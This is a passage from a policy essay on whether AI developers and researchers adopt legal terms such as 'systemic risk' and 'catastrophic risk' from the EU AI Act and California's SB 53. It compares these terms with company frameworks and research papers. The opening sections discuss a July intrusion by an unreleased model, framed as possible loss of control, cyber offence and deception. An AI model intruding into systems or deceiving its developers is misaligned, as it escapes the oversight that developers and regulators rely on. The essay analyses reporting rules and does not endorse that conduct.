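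In Europe, it is unclear whether the Act covered the models at all. Its definition excludes models used only for research before release, while the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as starting at its large training run. The rules would more easily cover GPT-5.6 Sol than the unreleased model. Even if the intrusion was not a "serious incident", it would probably count as a "near miss" under the Code. A signatory must reassess its whole safety framework after a near miss that is likely to indicate unacceptable risk. The American statutes have no near-miss category. The Commission treats signatories' submissions as confidential, so outsiders do not necessarily know whether OpenAI reported anything to it before the August requests for information.

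| Definition | Did the intrusion meet it? | What was missing or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk (three states) | The conduct, yes; the risk of mass harm, arguably | No casualties and nothing near $1 billion, though the definition requires only a risk of them |
| Critical safety incident, harm branches (three states) | No | Death, bodily injury or mass damage |
| Critical safety incident, deception branch (three states) | Unclear; a Californian official said the law's threshold was not met | Proof of deception, and a baseline for "increased" risk |
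| Serious incident (EU) | Possibly | Serious harm to property or rights, and coverage of an unreleased model |
| Loss of control and cyber offence (EU Code) | Evidence of both risks | Nothing, as neither requires harm to have occurred |

Arnold and Llerena would make developers report loss of control and model theft even when nobody is hurt. They would also include events that are unexpected, that show advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or that expose a security failure. They fairly point out that a company needs the information a report is supposed to supply before it can say whether a model was deceptive. Their broader list would bring in many reports of little value, but a report in California requires little more than a date and a short description.

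SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to the act's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not to "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident". The act's whistleblower protections define both of those terms again. There they apply to any foundation model, whatever its compute, and a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident even if it causes only property damage. Loss of control still counts only if it causes death or injury, so the second definition would not have covered July's events.

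### The developers' own vocabularies

The companies had written policies on dangerous models well before these laws. Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. Each uses its own scale. Anthropic introduced "AI Safety Levels", OpenAI sorts capabilities into "High" and "Critical", and Google defines "Critical Capability Levels".

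"Critical" therefore has at least three meanings. For OpenAI it is the upper of two capability thresholds, and for Google it is any level at which a model could cause severe harm without precautions. In California, a *critical* safety incident is mostly an injury that has already happened. Readers can easily confuse these meanings. In an August story about SB 53, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's upcoming model Astra had reached a critical safety threshold, but the threshold was OpenAI's rather than California's.

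The companies also set much higher thresholds for catastrophe than the law did. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI defined "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Taken literally, that means at least 2,000 people or $200 billion, about 40 times SB 53's casualty figure and 200 times its damage figure. Anthropic gave similar figures in the first version of its policy. A model that could help someone kill 500 people with a nerve agent would pose a catastrophic risk under California's law but would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The gap matters less in practice because both companies act on what a model can do, and a model able to help kill 500 people could often help kill 5,000.

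The Code's four risks make it possible to compare coverage. For Anthropic, the table uses the Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company published in December 2025 to comply with SB 53:

| Risk named in the Code | Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025) | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Google, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Covered, in the same terms | Tracks biological and chemical risks; nuclear and radiological risks are only a research category | Covered, in the same terms |
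| Loss of control | Covered, together with "sabotage" | Split among research categories such as "undermining safeguards" | Mapped onto "misalignment", with an exploratory approach |
| Cyber offence | Covered, in nearly the same terms | Mapped onto "cybersecurity" | Mapped onto "cyber" |
| Harmful manipulation | Not among the risks Anthropic listed when it announced the framework | Absent; OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in this version | Covered, in the same terms |

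OpenAI's version shows which terms its staff were used to before the Code and SB 53. Because it predates both, the missing terms do not show that the company ignored them.

Some developers go further and use the law's vocabulary throughout. One framework from November 2025 is built around "systemic risks" and uses the Code's four names as its main categories, but its definition differs from the Act's. It covers risks that could foreseeably cause large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, which is close to part of point 65 in the Act. The summary does not mention high-impact capabilities or the EU market. Those conditions determine what the EU may regulate, and a company's risk managers have little use for them.

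Anthropic deliberately kept its compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. When it published the framework, it said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and might go beyond the law or differ from it. Anthropic's staff can therefore use "catastrophic risk" in California's sense in the framework and the company's own term in the policy.

System cards, the reports that accompany new models, mostly use developers' own risk scales for their main conclusions. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 treats the model as "High" in biology and chemistry. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports an AI Safety Level, and Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro against its Critical Capability Levels. All three came out in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, but OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex on its same scale in February 2026. SB 53 allows developers to keep using their own scales.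 A developer may use its system card as the "transparency report" that the law requires if the card summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, and the law does not require it to label the results with the statutory term.

### When a house term gets legal force

SB 53 also makes companies answerable for wording they chose themselves, as a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released the model. OpenAI said it believed it had complied and called the relevant wording of its Preparedness Framework ambiguous, according to Fortune (2026). California's Attorney General, who alone can sue, would not confirm or deny an investigation.

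Neither side needed to argue about what "catastrophic risk" means, because a large developer breaks SB 53 if it fails to comply with its own framework. A judge in such a case would be interpreting the company's terms. Ambiguity in those terms was once a problem for the company's safety staff, and now it can also lead to penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This gives developers a reason to define their terms more carefully, but also to promise less in the framework that the state can enforce.

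### Uptake or two vocabularies

Companies bound by a legal definition have adopted it if they use it as defined where the law requires, agree with one another and the regulator on what it covers, and continue to use it where the law does not require it. The evidence differs for each of these three conditions.

Developers use the main legal terms in the documents they publish to comply with the law, at least as headings for the risks they cover. Their incident reports and summaries on internal use would reveal the most, but these are confidential. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors and publish redacted versions of their reports, which will provide a partial check.

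OpenAI and the Californian office seem to have agreed that July's intrusion fell outside the law. Their agreement concerned an easy part of the definition, since clearly no one was injured. Only the deception branch could have applied. No court has interpreted that branch, and two specialist lawyers could not say with confidence whether it covered the intrusion.

*Use elsewhere.* The legal terms are used least here. Companies still use their own scales to announce how dangerous a new model is, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.3-Codex after SB 53 took effect.

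This evidence better fits the view that companies keep separate legal and internal vocabularies than the view that they have adopted the law's terms. The two vocabularies are still connected, because a developer has to decide which of its own thresholds corresponds to a risk of 50 casualties, and a bad choice can be a violation. The legal term therefore influences what the company measures, even if its engineers never use it.

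Developers also have an innocent reason to keep their own terms. Deaths and dollar losses are outcomes, which nobody can count by testing an unreleased model. Engineers can test whether a model gives a novice useful help with a pathogen, so they need terms for capabilities. Legislators evidently understood this when they told developers to set their own thresholds.

Developers have reasons both to adopt the legal definition of "catastrophic risk" and to avoid the phrase. One definition now serves three states, and writing one document is less work than writing several. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and not only in filings. A company that declares its model free of "catastrophic risk" in a blog post could get into trouble if it means a more severe harm than the statute does. It can avoid this by using the phrase in its legal sense or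 by leaving it out of blog posts. Lawyers will often prefer to leave it out, which would make the legal term less widely used.

A developer may prefer to keep separate legal and voluntary vocabularies because a voluntary policy is easier to change and harder to enforce than a framework required by law. A developer that materially revises its SB 53 framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. For a company at the $500 million threshold, California's $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue, whereas the EU can fine it 3% or more. Companies are therefore likely to treat the EU's terms more carefully than California's, although nothing published so far shows this.

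In August, after the intrusion, OpenAI publicly asked California to toughen SB 53, which it had once opposed, according to The Next Web. The request may seem surprising, since the law's definition had just spared OpenAI a duty to report. OpenAI may sincerely have wanted a better law. It had also already disclosed its own incident, so a stricter rule would mainly require less forthcoming competitors to disclose more.

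### Did the companies write their own definitions?

If developers supplied the legal terms, their use of them is weak evidence that a law can change how anybody speaks. There is some evidence that they did. The drafters of the Code collected feedback through surveys and workshops for providers, as the European Commission (2025) explained when it published the third draft that March. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice". Company policies covered the dangers of weapons, hacking and uncontrolled models before any statute did.

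The objection does not hold in general. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting, according to their statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. In California, OpenAI opposed SB 53. The bill's casualty threshold fell from 100 to 50 while it was before the legislature, which widened the definition. A company editing the text for its own convenience would have tried to narrow it.

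Terms that the law and the companies already shared cannot show whether developers took them from the law, so the better evidence comes from cases where the two initially differed. California's figures for the size of a catastrophe have not visibly displaced the larger ones. "Harmful manipulation" is the best candidate so far for a legal term that a developer has adopted. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, and the Code named harmful manipulation as a systemic risk that July. In September, Google added a Critical Capability Level for "harmful manipulation" to its policy, although the Code does not require the policy to use any particular wording. Google's researchers had been working on manipulation for some time, however, and might have added the level anyway.

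## 2019 to 2026: whether researchers adopted the legal meanings

The European Commission can fine companies for misapplying the AI Act's terms, but university researchers can define terms such as "systemic risk" however they like. Any who adopted the legal meanings therefore did so by choice. To tell whether their usage changed, we need some idea of how they used the words before the laws existed. No early survey of researchers seems to have covered "systemic risk", but one from 2019 covered "AI" itself.

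### What researchers and policymakers meant by "AI" in 2019

*Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2019) sorted definitions of AI with a scheme from Russell and Norvig's textbook. The scheme classifies definitions by whether they compare machines with people or with an ideal of rationality, and by whether they concern thinking or behavior. Defining AI as computers doing what takes intelligence in humans compares machines with people, while defining it as systems that act to achieve specific goals compares them with an ideal.

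In two surveys, researchers recruited mainly through AI mailing lists gave their views on what counts as AI. In the first, 98 researchers judged whether six devices relied on AI. 93% said that Apple's assistant Siri did, 80% said that automated licence plate readers did, and nobody said that binoculars did. Only the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, divided them, with 60% saying it relied on AI. Only 18 took the option of writing their own definition of AI, and 72% of those definitions appealed to an ideal. In the second survey, 86 researchers chose the best of four ready-made definitions, and 65% chose one of the two "ideal" ones.

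For the policy side, Krafft and colleagues read 40 English-language documents published between 2017 and 2019. Fifteen contained recommendations about AI but no definition of it. Of the definitions in the other documents, 57% compared AI with human thought or behaviour. The term "policymakers" is loose here, since the writers included companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI.

A simpler check, a search for the word "human", gave a similar result. The word appeared in 28% of the researchers' definitions and 62% of those in the policy documents. But the search can misclassify definitions. Krafft and colleagues recommend the OECD's 2019 definition for policy because it resembles researchers' definitions, yet it contains the phrase "human-defined objectives", so their search would have grouped it with the policy documents' definitions.

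They worried that officials who pictured humanlike machines would neglect technology already in use, such as licence plate readers. In 2019 they called systems with humanlike abilities hypothetical, which few researchers would do now.

Researchers' and officials' definitions of "AI" have since grown closer, mostly because officials changed theirs. The final AI Act closely follows the OECD's revised definition, which Sun and colleagues traced to the same textbook. A researcher who now defines an AI system as the Act does may therefore be repeating what she learned as a student. Better evidence that researchers adopt legal meanings has to come from terms that legislators gave a new meaning, above all "general-purpose AI model" (GPAI model) and "systemic risk".

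### Citing the law and using another definition

Some researchers mention the legal meaning and then use a different one. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) examines how scientists use foundation models, drawing on 522,248 papers that cite them. It lists the AI Act, Stanford and the US Department of Homeland Security among several sources of definitions, but its results do not depend on the reference to the Act. It gives its own definition, in which a foundation model takes substantial investment to develop but others can efficiently adapt it to many tasks.

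*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) uses the Act's term "systemic risk" more often, because it concerns how courts might assign liability for harm from AI. That is a legal purpose, so it does not count as spillover. Even this paper usually calls the technology "frontier AI" rather than using the Act's term.

Researchers working in the EU do not always follow the Act's distinctions either. *Understanding Foundation Models* (2024), partly funded by Science Foundation Ireland, appeared two months after the Act was published. It opens with "Foundation Models or Frontier Models" and gives both terms the same abbreviation, whereas the Act puts the most capable models in a separate tier. This is only one paper, and the legal tiers hardly matter to its subject, technological trends.

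Researchers sometimes have a good reason to ignore a legal threshold. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audits 18,574 academic papers to measure how far the models researchers test lag behind the best available. It defines the frontier by a capability index instead of the 10^25 or 10^26 operations in the statutes. On that index, the gap grew from 7.6 points in April 2023 to 22.5 in April 2026. A fixed compute threshold could not measure this gap, because a model like GPT-4, which probably exceeded the EU's figure, would still exceed it long after better models had overtaken it.

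### Turning the Act into search terms and benchmarks

A legal meaning has more influence when a study's results depend on it. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) set out to catalogue the systemic risks that academics had already described. They quote the Act's definition of systemic risk in full and say they adopt it throughout.

They took their search terms partly from the Act's use of "systemic risk" and its examples, and partly from earlier papers on large-scale harm. In May 2024 they tried two searches in three databases. One looked for words such as "systemic" and "risk" separately, and about 13% of the results they checked were relevant. The other required whole phrases, such as "systemic risk" or "existential harm", and about 25% were relevant, so they used that one. The rest of the process went as follows:

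1. The search found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates.
2. Three reviewers independently screened the titles and abstracts, which left 112.
3. They checked those 112 more thoroughly and kept 86.
4. From a rapid review of the 86, they drew up 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources of such risks.

The categories include loss of control, damage to democracy, discrimination and concentration of power. Uuk and colleagues call the list a first version and say more thorough coding will follow.

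The list is wider than the definition they adopted. In summarising the Act, they call systemic risks "large-scale threats that can affect entire societies or economies", which omits the condition that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. Their categories include harm to non-humans, such as the creation of AI that can suffer, and their sources include online business models that depend on advertising. These could be serious problems, but advertising caused problems long before the most advanced AI models existed. The 86 papers also don't show that other academics had adopted the Act's term, because a search for "existential risk" can find papers that never use "systemic risk".

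They chose the Act's definition partly because they expect the first comprehensive AI law to set a precedent around the world, though they acknowledge that "systemic risk" means something else in finance. New conventions often spread this way, with people adopting a meaning partly because they expect others to. Matsui describes a similar process, in which speakers copy a new use from one another.

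Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, went further in *COMPL-AI Framework* and turned the Act's duties into tests. They derived technical requirements from six ethical principles in the Act and matched these to existing benchmarks where they could. When they tested 12 well-known language models, the smaller ones generally did badly on robustness and safety, and almost all 12 struggled with fairness and non-discrimination.

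The project is weaker evidence of spillover than it may seem, because most of its vocabulary came from research. Guldimann and colleagues say that they interpreted the Act using the terms of current technical work, so engineers did not need to learn new ones. They also did not address which models belong in which legal category, so none of their scores depends on what "systemic risk" means.

Some of the translations are loose. The Act requires that people who deploy a high-risk system be able to interpret its output. Guldimann and colleagues found no interpretability method that worked well enough on large language models, so they tested calibration instead, meaning whether a model that claims to be 80% sure is right about 80% of the time. A well-calibrated model can still be impossible to understand. They admit that the measure misses aspects of interpretability, and they warn that the suite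 is not an official audit. The fairness toolkits that turned the four-fifths rule into a "disparate impact" score often came without such warnings.

The word "corrigible" caused a more serious mismatch. When the Commission considers adding a use of AI to the high-risk list, Article 7 requires it to consider whether the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible". For example, an agency can correct a wrongly refused benefit by paying it later. In alignment research, "corrigibility" usually means that a system lets people correct it or shut it down. Guldimann and colleagues treated Article 7 as a reason to want corrigibility in models, found no clear technical definition or benchmark for it, and called for more research. That research may well be worth doing, but Article 7 is about whether outcomes can be reversed, and a model that accepts every correction from its developer could still be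 used for decisions that nobody can reverse.

### Writing in the Act's vocabulary

Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) come fairly close to using the Act's legal meanings as ordinary vocabulary, rather than quoting or translating them. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, a long catalogue of risks and ways to manage them, they say they chose their terms to align closely with the Act. They use "GPAI model" throughout, while noting that people in British and American debates often prefer "frontier model" or "foundation model".

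Their definitions nevertheless differ from the official ones. They count a biology model as general-purpose if it can do a broad range of tasks within biology, such as working out chemical syntheses and generating treatment plans. Under guidelines the Commission published the following year, a model limited to one field, such as the protein model ESM3, would probably not qualify. The researchers also define systemic risk as risk that threatens aspects of society, with harms that can spread rapidly across the value chain. Like the definition from Uuk's group, theirs does not mention the most advanced models, though they mention high-impact capabilities when they explain how the Act classifies models.

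*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, adapts NIST's voluntary framework for use by developers of large models. The January 2025 version combines the European and American labels, replacing most mentions of "general purpose AI systems" with "GPAI/foundation models". It defines the combined label with the definition that Stanford researchers gave for foundation models in 2021.

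Barrett and colleagues say that their usage is very similar to the Act's, except that they include models used only for research. They have good reason to include them, since someone with access to a dangerous model inside a laboratory might misuse it even if the laboratory never sells it. Barrett and colleagues also keep "frontier model" for the most capable systems and say that it corresponds approximately to both the EU's upper tier and the "dual-use foundation model" of Biden's executive order. It can't correspond exactly to both, because the order's category depended on dangerous abilities and the EU's depends on how a model compares with the best models.

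In all these cases, researchers adopted the term more readily than the conditions attached to it. Some of the omissions were deliberate and sensible. Researchers who want to understand a danger, for example, have no reason to care whether it affects the EU market.

Most of this work also had a regulatory purpose, so it is doubtful evidence of spillover. Uuk and his co-authors hoped to inform compliance guidance, Guldimann's team designed its tests around the Act, and Gipiškis and his co-authors wrote text for inclusion in standards. One aim of Barrett's group was to help developers comply. None of them had to use the Act's words, but people who write for regulators have an obvious reason to use regulators' terms. A machine-learning paper unrelated to regulation that used "systemic risk" in the Act's sense would be much better evidence.

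### The International AI Safety Report's own terms

The *International AI Safety Report* is a better test, because it summarises science for governments in general and makes no policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), some as advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU.

Bengio and colleagues use "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks. The label is close to the Act's, but they apply it more widely. They include models like AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, because people can adapt them to several tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact or designing small proteins. Like ESM3, AlphaFold 3 generates neither language nor images, so it would not meet the Commission's indicative criterion. In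 counting it as general-purpose, Bengio and colleagues agree with the researchers who want the Act to cover ESM3.

They depart further from the Act on "systemic risk", and say so in a footnote. They use the term for risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. Their two examples are effects on the labour market and threats to human autonomy. Their chapter on systemic risks covers none of the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice names as systemic. They discuss biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions.

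| Use of "systemic risk" | Mass job losses | A biological weapon made with AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act and Code of Practice | Arguable; not one of the four named risks | Yes, a named risk |
| Uuk and colleagues | Yes, under "economy" | Yes, under "warfare" |
| Bengio and colleagues | Yes, a main example | No, a risk from malicious use |

Some people have used more than one of these senses. Carina Prunkl, a lead writer of the 2026 edition, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Lucia Velasco, members of its writing group, also co-wrote the 2024 taxonomy that adopted the Act's definition. This does not show that any of them changed her mind, because a contributor to a large report does not choose all its terms. The pattern does resemble that of Matsui's dialect speakers, who switch senses according to their audience.

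### "Alignment", "control" and "trustworthiness"

Many of the field's central terms still have no settled meaning. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society about what the field of AI security should do next. The resulting agenda includes a standard taxonomy of terms, which ranked ninth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance in the experts' scores.

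According to Gekker and colleagues, "alignment" can mean alignment with a particular user or with the values of society. "Control" can mean the general problem of steering AI systems or a specific set of safeguards for artificial general intelligence. "Trustworthiness" may cover robustness, transparency or many other ethical matters. This is their own observation, without a count of how often each meaning occurs, and they propose large surveys to find out how different communities use the terms.

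The AI Act defines neither of the first two words, so they are poor tests of whether law changes usage. "Trustworthiness" is a better test. NIST listed seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in 2023, and in 2026 people in the field still disagree about what the word covers. But NIST could not bind anyone, and people can emphasise different characteristics from its list.

Gekker and colleagues also suggest analysing the AI Act and American state bills for ambiguous terms, and helping legislative staff write more precisely. They want specialists to agree on meanings before legislators adopt them, as happened with "AI system".

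### Counting the words

These examples cannot show how common each usage is, because a search for papers that mention the Act will find some. Nobody appears to have published a count of how often researchers use "GPAI", "systemic risk", "foundation model" and "frontier model" over time, or in which sense they use them.

The nearest figures measure how many papers are about foundation models, not how many use a particular term. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) reports that such papers made up 2.07% of those accepted at eight major conferences in 2022, 10.29% in 2023 and 34.64% in 2024. Nearly all of this seventeenfold rise came before the AI Act was law. Almost any term for these models would have become more common with that growth, so a useful study would measure each term's share among papers about large models, not among all papers.

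It would also need to compare several legal dates, since each affected different words:

| Date | Event | Words to follow |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order | "Dual-use foundation model" |
| July 2024 | Publication of the AI Act | "GPAI model", "systemic risk" |
| January 2025 | Revocation of the order | "Dual-use foundation model", which should decline if it depended on the order |
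| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | "Frontier model", "catastrophic risk" |

For each date, the researchers would compare papers from before and after, by authors inside and outside the jurisdiction. Suppose the share of papers that use "GPAI model" rises from 5% to 25% among EU authors and from 4% to 14% among others. The estimated effect of being in the EU is then

(25 − 5) − (14 − 4) = 10 percentage points.

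The subtraction removes any trend that affects both groups equally. It works only if the two groups would have changed at the same rate without the Act, which the researchers could check by comparing how each group was changing before it. They should also code technical and governance papers separately. Governance scholars write about laws as part of their work, so a rise among them would be much weaker evidence of adoption than a rise among engineers.

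Counting words would be easy, but the coders would also have to record whether an author only cites the legal meaning, builds a measurement on it or uses it as ordinary vocabulary. To find out which sense an author has in mind, they could check how she treats borderline cases, such as whether she applies the term to a model that never leaves the laboratory, or calls a risk systemic if a much weaker model could cause it. The coders should not know a paper's date or the authors' countries. Even then they would often disagree. When two people sorted the 18 definitions in the 2019 survey into four types, they initially agreed on only 56% of them.

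If the EU share rose from 5% to 10% while the other share stayed at 5%, the study would need about 730 papers in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the usual statistical conventions. *Frontier Lag* audited more than 18,000 papers, so a study of this size is possible, though there may not be enough European governance papers.

The design would probably understate the Act's influence. American and Chinese companies sell models in Europe, and many papers have authors on several continents, so the comparison group would have been exposed to the Act too. A smaller problem is that a conference paper may appear many months after its authors wrote it, so the date of the first public draft better indicates when they chose their words.

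### How a legal meaning reaches a research paper

Such a study could show that usage had changed but not why. Researchers can pick up legal meanings in several ways, some of which involve little persuasion.

Public money can lead researchers to use legal terms, because a regulator that pays for an evaluation can specify what the evaluators must measure. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, for instance, assembled outside experts to study generality, high-impact capabilities and reach, all categories or criteria in the EU AI Act. Experts who take such work may use the client's terms in the report and return to their own in their next paper.

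Compliance benchmarks can stay in use longer. A test takes effort to build but very little to reuse, so researchers with no interest in the Act may run the COMPL-AI suite because it is free and convenient. They would then report results under headings, such as "cyberattack resilience", that its designers derived from legal duties. The fairness toolkits spread the four-fifths figure in much the same way.

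Standards committees can take wording from researchers as well as supply it to them. Gipiškis and colleagues placed their entire catalogue in the public domain so that anyone writing a standard or a code could copy passages without attribution. If a committee did so, engineers might later learn the wording as official text, and historians would struggle to trace it to a research paper.

Individual authors also connect the two fields. Gutierrez helped write a 2022 definition of general-purpose AI systems that the European Parliament's draft resembled, then used the final Act's definition of systemic risk in the 2024 taxonomy. Barrett's group still quotes the 2022 definition. When people who helped shape a law use its terms in their research, their papers are weak evidence that other researchers have adopted those terms.

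### Whether researchers should adopt the legal meanings

Shared definitions would make results easier to compare. Legal definitions are public and free to use, and they change less often than research trends. If outside researchers measured what developers have to report, they could also check developers' compliance reports more easily.

This argument is strongest for precise definitions. Two teams that use the 10^25 threshold will usually agree on which models exceed it, provided they know the compute. The argument is weaker for "systemic risk", since two groups of researchers set out to follow the Act's definition in 2024 and both left parts of it out. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reports a deeper objection from Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario, which is that computer scientists, social scientists and lawyers can each model systemic risk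 legitimately and still get incompatible results, and no regulator has a principled method for choosing among them. If so, sharing the term would hide a disagreement that different terms would have made obvious.

Researchers who study only what a legal definition covers can also miss risks that legislators left out. Hacker and colleagues argue that the Act ties systemic risk too closely to the most advanced models, whereas decades of work on finance focused on how institutions interact. They argue that ordinary models could also cause systemic harm, for example if many organisations depend on the same one, several similar models fail together, or a government builds a flawed model into policing. They would judge such risks by the scale of the damage, whether the harm to society exceeds the sum of individual harms, whether it is reversible, and how far it can cascade.

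Guldimann and colleagues give the best reply. They argue that research was already being steered, because developers and benchmark designers had concentrated on capabilities and neglected fairness, privacy and robustness, and they expect the Act to correct some of that. Legal categories may therefore broaden research in one area while narrowing it in another. The danger of narrowing is greatest when funding and publication both depend on the legal category, because researchers then have little reason to study a model just below the threshold.

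Critics also object that legislators bargain over definitions and regulators adjust them for reasons unrelated to what the terms describe. The Commission raised its draft threshold for generality and California's legislators lowered their casualty figure, but neither change reflected a discovery about AI. Hacker and colleagues cite similar concerns that political pressure and negotiation with the platforms will determine what "systemic risk" means in the EU's Digital Services Act.

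Academic definitions are political too. Companies fund much of the research, and "frontier model" is a flattering name for a product. A legislature at least debates its definitions in public, and voters can remove its members. That supports its right to decide who must file a report, but it isn't evidence that 50 casualties marks a natural boundary. Scientists can usually avoid choosing a threshold by publishing a model's compute, its scores and the expected number of casualties in each scenario, so that regulators and other researchers can apply their own.

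A researcher can also say whose meaning she is using. Writing "systemic risk under the AI Act" instead of "systemic risk" would have prevented most of the confusion between the meanings used by the Act, the economists and the *International AI Safety Report*. Cohen and Nissim similarly called their mathematical version of a GDPR concept "predicate singling out". A separate name lets researchers test a legal category closely without accepting that legislators drew its boundaries correctly.
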